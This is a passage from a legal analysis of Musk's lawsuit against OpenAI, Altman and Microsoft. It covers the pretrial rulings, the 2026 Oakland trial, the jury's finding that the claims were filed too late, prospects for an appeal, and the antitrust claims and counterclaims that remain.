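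OpenAI's second argument against the trust claim was that Musk had not given it the $38 million. Some of the money went through YC.org, a charity that accepted gifts for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption. The rest went through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund takes a tax deduction at once and later recommends a charity, but the fund owns the money and has no legal duty to follow the recommendation. OpenAI concluded that Musk had no interest left to enforce, and that if anyone was the settlor, it was Vanguard, Fidelity or YC.org.

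OpenAI relied on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a donor could not sue his fund for charging excessive fees. Gonzalez Rogers found the case too different to control this one. Pinkert had sued the fund itself over money he had no right to direct, while Musk was suing the charity that ultimately received his money, which he had used his right to recommend. Nobody had identified an occasion when an intermediary failed to pass on Musk's money. She added that OpenAI's rule would weaken enforcement of many charitable trusts.

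That is a sensible policy, but it does not fully answer the point about ownership. A right to advise does not include a right to impose conditions, and OpenAI said there was no evidence that the intermediaries had imposed any. Gonzalez Rogers treated Musk as the creator of the trust without explaining how he could create one with property he no longer owned, and an appeals court might want a fuller explanation.

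OpenAI also reopened the question of whether settlors can sue, arguing that a federal court must apply California law as it stands and that no California case had endorsed the third Restatement's rule. Gonzalez Rogers replied that California courts regularly use the third Restatement as the successor to the second, and that nothing required them to adopt it one provision at a time. Finally, OpenAI argued that the California statute on who may sue over a charity's assets did not cover it because it was a Delaware corporation. In a footnote, she held that the statute applied because OpenAI had its headquarters and built up its charitable assets in California.

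### Brockman's notes

The fraud claim depended on what Altman and Brockman had told Musk in late 2017 and what they privately intended. OpenAI argued that being "enthusiastic" about the nonprofit structure was a feeling, not a statement of fact. But under California law, a person who makes a promise without intending to keep it misrepresents a fact. Musk's lawyers had obtained evidence of intent in Brockman's private electronic notes.

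In September 2017, Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In November, after he and Altman had reassured Musk, he wrote that they "truly want the b-corp", a type of for-profit company. He wrote, "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and that if they became a b-corp three months later, "then it was a lie". He also thought it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk.

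Gonzalez Rogers held that Brockman's notes could suggest an intention to deceive. They can also be read more innocently. When Brockman wrote that he could not claim to be committed, he may have been deciding not to lie. But he kept telling Musk until January 2018 that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit, which makes that reading harder to accept. The notes are also better evidence about Brockman than about Altman.

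OpenAI also argued that Musk could hardly have relied on the assurances, because he had testified that he suspected in 2017 that he was being "swindled". Gonzalez Rogers thought a jury could find that the assurances had worked, since he gave just under $10 million more after leaving the board. He had given most of his money before the assurances, but in her view that affected the damages or the time limit, not whether there had been a fraud.

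### When should Musk have known?

Musk filed the federal suit in August 2024. Fraud had a three-year limit, so that claim was too late if he discovered the fraud, or should have, before August 2021. Unjust enrichment had a two-year limit, so the cut-off for that claim was August 2022. To argue that he had sued too late, OpenAI cited his suspicions in 2017, the terms Altman sent him in August 2018 for the for-profit subsidiary, the draft announcement of March 2019 and Microsoft's public $1 billion investment in July 2019.

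Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and disclosed very little. Altman had told him that the subsidiary's investors "should never expect a profit", although the cap on profits was above $250 billion. There was no evidence that Altman had told him about that figure or the transfer of nearly all the nonprofit's assets. Musk said he did not understand these changes until 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion. Gonzalez Rogers found "competing narratives" that a jury would have to resolve.

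In considering whether Musk had sued too late, she did not weigh his public statement in September 2020 that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft", though she mentioned it elsewhere in the order. He wrote it almost a year before the cut-off for the fraud claim, and someone who believed it would seem to have had reason to investigate. She could still properly leave the question to a jury, but the evidence that Musk had sued too late was already strong. She did not rule on whether the charitable-trust claim was too late, because OpenAI had not argued that in this motion.

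### One claim left against Microsoft

Microsoft defeated two of the three claims it faced. The claim that it had interfered with Musk's contract failed because he had abandoned the contract claim. The unjust-enrichment claim failed because Musk had given Microsoft nothing directly, and his lawyers conceded that it duplicated the third claim, that Microsoft had aided and abetted a breach of fiduciary duty.

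That third claim required proof that Microsoft actually knew of the breach it was assisting. Musk's best evidence was a 2018 email from Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Notes of an October 2020 meeting also show that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wanted to think through Musk's perspective. Microsoft answered that OpenAI had assured it in every investment agreement that the deal broke no obligation to anyone else. Gonzalez Rogers held that these assurances contradicted Musk's evidence but did not cancel it. Scott's email shows only that he expected donors to object, but a jury could infer from it that he knew OpenAI owed them a legal duty.

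### The case that went to trial

In her pretrial order of 25 March 2026, Gonzalez Rogers allowed OpenAI's witnesses to mention their negotiations with the attorneys general, the officials who protect charities. The witnesses could not tell the jury that these officials had let the restructuring proceed, because nobody from either office would be available for cross-examination. She also allowed OpenAI to question Musk about xAI, which bore on his credibility and financial motives.

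She also allowed Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, to testify. Wazzan attributed 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value to Musk, considering Musk's share of the early funding, the stake Musk had proposed for himself in 2017, his stake in xAI and his non-financial help. The estimate is generous, given that Musk supplied little more than a quarter of the donations up to 2020. Gonzalez Rogers stressed that she was deciding whether the method was reliable enough for a jury to hear, not whether she agreed with it.

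Musk's lawyers sought up to $134 billion in wrongful gains, roughly 3,500 times his donations, and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to Quartz (2026). He also wanted Altman and Brockman removed from their jobs. In April, OpenAI called the proposed remedies a last-minute "legal ambush", Fortune (2026) reported.

These requests would have been hard to grant even if Musk had proved his case. Paying Musk himself would not repair a breach of a charitable trust, and reversing the restructuring would affect investors who were not parties to the lawsuit. Gonzalez Rogers had already objected, in February 2025, to a proposed order that would have left her running the business. She divided the trial into a liability phase, on whether anyone had broken the law, and a remedies phase, on what she should order, which would be needed only if Musk won the liability phase.

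Musk withdrew both fraud claims before the trial. Fraud claims, unlike trust claims, carry a right to a jury, so their withdrawal probably made it easier for Gonzalez Rogers to use an advisory jury and make the final decision herself.

Three claims went to trial: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, and aiding and abetting against Microsoft. Fortune described the remaining case as only the first two. Reports could easily leave out the Microsoft claim because it depended on the first claim. Microsoft could not have aided a breach unless OpenAI or its leaders had breached a duty to Musk.

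## The 2026 trial, the verdict and the claims left over

Jury selection began in Oakland on Monday 27 April 2026, and Musk spent part of the day mocking OpenAI's leaders on X. Before opening statements on Tuesday, Gonzalez Rogers told both sides to "control your propensity to use social media", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Lectures Musk, Altman on Trading Social Media Barbs* (2026).

The jurors heard more than 20 witnesses over eleven days. No single document settled the three claims or whether Musk had sued in time. In the second week, Gonzalez Rogers said the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026).

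### AI safety and Stuart Russell

Each side accused the other of not caring enough about AI safety. Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped them from offering evidence on the subject or arguing about it at length, and she did not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). With the jury out of the room, she said a federal court might one day hold a trial over AI's harm to humanity, but "that is not this trial". She also remarked that Musk, who said OpenAI's for-profit structure created safety risks, was building a for-profit company "in the exact space".

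Her best-known ruling on the subject concerned Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and leading AI safety researcher. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reports that she would not let him tell the jury that artificial general intelligence might wipe out humanity, and that she barred the word "extinction" as prejudicial, meaning likely to make jurors decide for an improper reason, such as fear.

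The ruling on extinction is easy to defend. Whether AI could kill everyone has no bearing on what terms Musk attached to his gifts or when he learned that OpenAI had broken them. A juror who believed that humanity's survival was at stake might also have cared less about those two questions.

Her broader limits on safety evidence are more debatable. At trial, Musk said his gifts were for the *safe*, open-source development of AI, and his lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, argued in closing that OpenAI had failed to put safety first. If safety was a term of the trust, OpenAI's safety record was relevant to whether it had breached the trust. But the jury never reached the question of breach, so these limits probably did not affect the result.

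### Trouble over Musk's bid

Gonzalez Rogers was stern with Musk's lawyers, particularly over his 2025 bid for OpenAI's assets. On 30 April, during Musk's cross-examination, his lawyers failed to object to a document, which allowed wide-ranging evidence about the bid. She paused the trial to question them about the bid, according to Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid*.

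The next day, she criticised Marc Toberoff for eliciting "waste of time" testimony about the bid. He had been slow to admit his own part in the episode, and she told him he "shouldn't throw young lawyers under the bus" (Atkins, 2026, *Don't 'Throw' Young Attys Under Bus, Judge Warns Musk Atty*).

On the eleventh day, Molo and OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, argued over whether to correct a misstatement Molo had made. Molo said it was ironic to dwell on that and not on Altman's alleged lies. Gonzalez Rogers cut him off and said, "this entire trial is a giant irony", according to Local News Matters.

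### What the jury would have decided about the trust

On 14 May, after closing arguments, Gonzalez Rogers gave the jurors 17 pages of instructions. She again distinguished general from specific gifts, but her example of a specific purpose was now a gift to a hospital for research "on a particular disease", according to Piedmont Exedra's *In the hands of humans* (2026). Her January order had been more helpful to Musk because it accepted "medical research" at a research hospital as specific enough.

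Musk argued that he had attached conditions to his donations, relying partly on a 2015 message in which he told Altman that governance was "critical" and that he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. The message shows that he cared about governance before he donated, but it does not state a condition. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, told the jury that no testimony or evidence showed any restriction on his donations.

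The two sides also disagreed about what would count as a breach. OpenAI pointed out that its nonprofit's stake in the company was worth about $200 billion, making the nonprofit one of the richest charities in the world. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) reported Molo's reply that a man who steals a million dollars from a bank cannot defend himself by saying he left $100 million behind. The comparison works only if OpenAI's leaders took something that belonged to the charity. OpenAI argued that the for-profit company had created most of the value and that the charity would have been far poorer without it.

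### Counting back from August 2024

The jurors first had to decide whether Musk had sued in time. According to Piedmont Exedra, Gonzalez Rogers gave them a time limit for each claim, and the cut-off dates depend on when Musk sued each defendant.

| Claim | Defendants | Time limit | Date of suit | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | 3 years | 5 August 2024 | 5 August 2021 |
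| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | 2 years | 5 August 2024 | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting | Microsoft | 3 years | 14 November 2024 | 14 November 2021 |

A claim was too late if Musk knew or should have known before its cut-off date that he could bring it. A person who has good reason to be suspicious is expected to investigate, so the law treats him as knowing whatever a reasonable investigation would have uncovered.

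OpenAI's lawyers questioned Musk about the years before 2021. He admitted that he had received the terms for the for-profit subsidiary and had known of Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019. According to Subburam (2026), in *How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense*, the lawyers also used the end of his donations in 2017 and of his rent payments in 2020 as signs of early misgivings. Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, repeatedly returned to Musk's September 2020 post about Microsoft's capture of OpenAI, in which Musk had complained that this seemed "like the opposite of open".

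If Musk should have known of his claims by then, he had until September 2023 to sue for breach of trust, and he sued about 11 months late. The unjust-enrichment claim was almost two years late, and the claim against Microsoft was 14 months late. The trust claim would still have been late if the court had counted from his first lawsuit, which he filed in February 2024.

Musk answered each piece of evidence. He testified that a subsidiary with capped profits did not violate the nonprofit's goal. He said that after the 2020 post, Altman texted him that OpenAI was "staying on the mission as a non-profit". Musk said he realised what had happened only in late 2022, around the time of Microsoft's $10 billion deal, which Molo called a "horse of a different color". According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), Musk said the deal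 had removed the caps on profits. If the jury believed him, he had filed all his claims in time, though the unjust enrichment claim by only a few months.

Musk's side made two arguments. The first was that the breach happened in 2023, so the limitations period could not have started earlier. The second was that the breach happened earlier, but Altman's reassurances kept Musk from seeing it. The first argument fit badly with the rest of his case, because Molo also told the jury that OpenAI had reduced the nonprofit to a "shell" after 2019 by moving its staff and intellectual property into the subsidiary. If that was the breach, it happened well before the cut-off.

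The second argument was better, since someone reassured by a trusted partner has some excuse for not investigating. But Altman's text, as Musk described it, addressed only the nonprofit structure, and Musk's public complaint in 2020 was also about openness.

The defendants' position was awkward too, because they had to argue that Musk should have noticed a wrong they denied committing. These arguments are consistent, since a defendant can say that nothing improper happened and that, if it did, the plaintiff knew the relevant facts years ago.

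### The verdict

The jury of six women and three men began deliberating at 8:30 on the morning of 18 May. While they deliberated, Gonzalez Rogers started the remedies phase, hearing testimony from Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, about the $134 billion that Musk now wanted paid to OpenAI's nonprofit rather than to himself. At 10:23, about an hour into the testimony, the courtroom deputy handed the judge a note, and she announced, "We have a verdict", according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

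The jurors unanimously found that Musk had brought both the trust claim and the unjust-enrichment claim too late. *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, by Chakraborty, describes how they then skipped every other question, as the verdict form required. They therefore did not consider the defences of laches, which bars a plaintiff whose unreasonable delay has harmed the other side, or "unclean hands", which bars one who has behaved badly in the same matter. They also did not consider the claim against Microsoft, although the Daily Journal reported that they had found it too late as well. That claim failed because it depended on the trust claim.

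Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted the verdict and dismissed all three claims, including the one against Microsoft, which ended the remedies phase. "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict," she said. She added that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported it, which was why she had been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot". She said she would issue a brief written ruling.

The jurors found only that Musk's claims were filed too late. Neither they nor the judge decided whether his gifts had created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI had breached one, although Law360 wrote that the jury had "cleared" OpenAI of breaching the trust. FindLaw wrote that the jury had concluded that Musk was aware of OpenAI's change of status before 2021, but the jurors could have reached their verdict by finding that he should have been aware of it.

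Savitt also overstated the verdict. Outside the courthouse, he called the decision "substantive" and said the jurors had found Musk's stories to be "just that: stories, not facts". The jurors may well have disbelieved Musk about when he realised what was happening, but they made no finding on whether OpenAI had kept to its mission.

### Musk's attack on the judge

Musk wrote on X that the judge and jury had never ruled on the merits, "just on a calendar technicality", as Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026) reported. He was right that they had not ruled on the merits, but "technicality" suggests that he lost on a minor procedural point, when both sides had spent much of the trial on what he knew and when. Gonzalez Rogers had also refused to end the case over timing before trial, because she thought a jury should hear his explanation.

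He also called her a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury "as a fig leaf", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). The fig-leaf charge has a little truth in it, since the verdict was only advisory and the legal decision was hers. But she had said before the jury deliberated that she would probably follow its verdict, and there is no sign that she steered the nine jurors towards their unanimous answer. If she had wanted to rule against Musk, she could have done so in 2025 by finding that he lacked standing. The "activist" label doesn't fit well either, because she ruled against him by enforcing an ordinary time limit, and her boldest legal step in the case, letting a donor sue as a settlor, helped him.

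The Philadelphia Inquirer also quoted Musk's most serious complaint, that she had given "a free license to loot charities" to anyone who could hide the theft for long enough. The rule she gave the jury was meant to prevent that. The time limit for suing would not have started if OpenAI's leaders had hidden the breach so well that a reasonable person in Musk's position could not have found it. The jury decided that they had not hidden it that well.

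Musk also said that the ruling set a precedent. OpenAI and Microsoft had worried about this argument during the trial and asked Gonzalez Rogers to tell the jurors that their verdict "does not create legal precedent", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft ask judge to instruct jury on Musk statements* (2026). They were right that a jury's verdict sets no precedent, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges either. Musk's appeal is more likely to create the precedent he fears, because a published decision by the Ninth Circuit would bind federal trial judges across the western states.

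### The appeal

Molo told Gonzalez Rogers in court that Musk intended to appeal. She suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing of Musk's claims was a question of fact (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

Appeals courts decide questions of law afresh, but they rarely overturn a trial judge's findings of fact. Under the federal rules, they may do so only if a finding is "clearly erroneous", which the Supreme Court has said means the appeals court has a "definite and firm conviction" that the judge made a mistake. If the evidence supports two reasonable readings, the trial judge's choice stands because she, unlike the appeals judges, saw the witnesses. Here, a judge could reasonably read the 2020 post as a sign that Musk already knew enough to sue.

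The jury's advisory verdict gives the judgment little formal protection on appeal. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that advisory verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court. The Ninth Circuit would review Gonzalez Rogers's own findings, which the federal rules require her to make even with an advisory jury.

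Her remarks from the bench left a minor ground for appeal on this point. She said that substantial evidence supported the jury's finding, which is how judges usually explain leaving a binding verdict in place. With an advisory jury, the judge has to state her own findings. A written ruling that included them would fix the problem. Without one, an appeals court would probably send the case back for proper findings before ordering a new trial.

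Musk would have a better chance arguing a question of law, for example that the 2023 deal was a separate breach with its own time limit, whatever he knew about earlier events. Even if he won that argument, he would still have to prove that the trust existed and was breached, and OpenAI would still have its defences of laches and unclean hands.

Musk may also have to wait to appeal. A party can normally appeal only after the trial court finishes the whole case, and Gonzalez Rogers had put the antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims on hold. A judge can enter final judgment on some claims early if she sees no good reason for delay. Molo said he expected to ask for permission to appeal without waiting for the rest.

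It is unclear whether she has entered that judgment or whether Musk has filed his appeal. The Decoder (2026) used the word "appeals" in a May headline, but its article reported only that he would appeal. xAI filed an appeal in July 2026, but in a different lawsuit, in which it accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets (MLex, *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

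### The antitrust claims and the counterclaims

Around 1 July 2026, Gonzalez Rogers appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, as mediator. He can help the parties settle but cannot impose a result. The mediation covers the antitrust claims, the counterclaims and "all claims that have not reached Final Judgment", according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). If she had not yet entered final judgment on the claims Musk lost in May, the talks could cover those too.

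On 10 July, Swift and Wilts (2026) reported in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that Musk had won an order that "could lead to" the court considering his antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft. It is unclear whether Gonzalez Rogers lifted the stay or only set out steps towards lifting it.

The trial probably made those claims harder to win. Gonzalez Rogers said one lesson of it was that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry" (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*). Evidence of strong competition hurts any claim that depends on harm to the market as a whole. It hurts xAI's claim of an investor boycott less, since xAI may not need to prove such harm, but in March 2025 she had already found the evidence for the boycott claim thin.

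Musk's companies sued Apple and OpenAI in a separate antitrust case in Texas, which is not before Gonzalez Rogers. *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims* (Katz, 2026) reports that the companies resolved their claims against Apple in September 2026 but continued those against OpenAI.

OpenAI's counterclaims, which accuse Musk of harassment and a sham bid, also remained unresolved after the trial. The jurors did not decide why Musk had sued, so OpenAI still has to prove its accusations, although Savitt said the verdict confirmed that the lawsuit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk filed a reply to the counterclaims in August 2026, the latest reported step in the case. Parties do not usually have to answer claims that are on hold, so his reply suggests that this part of the lawsuit had resumed.
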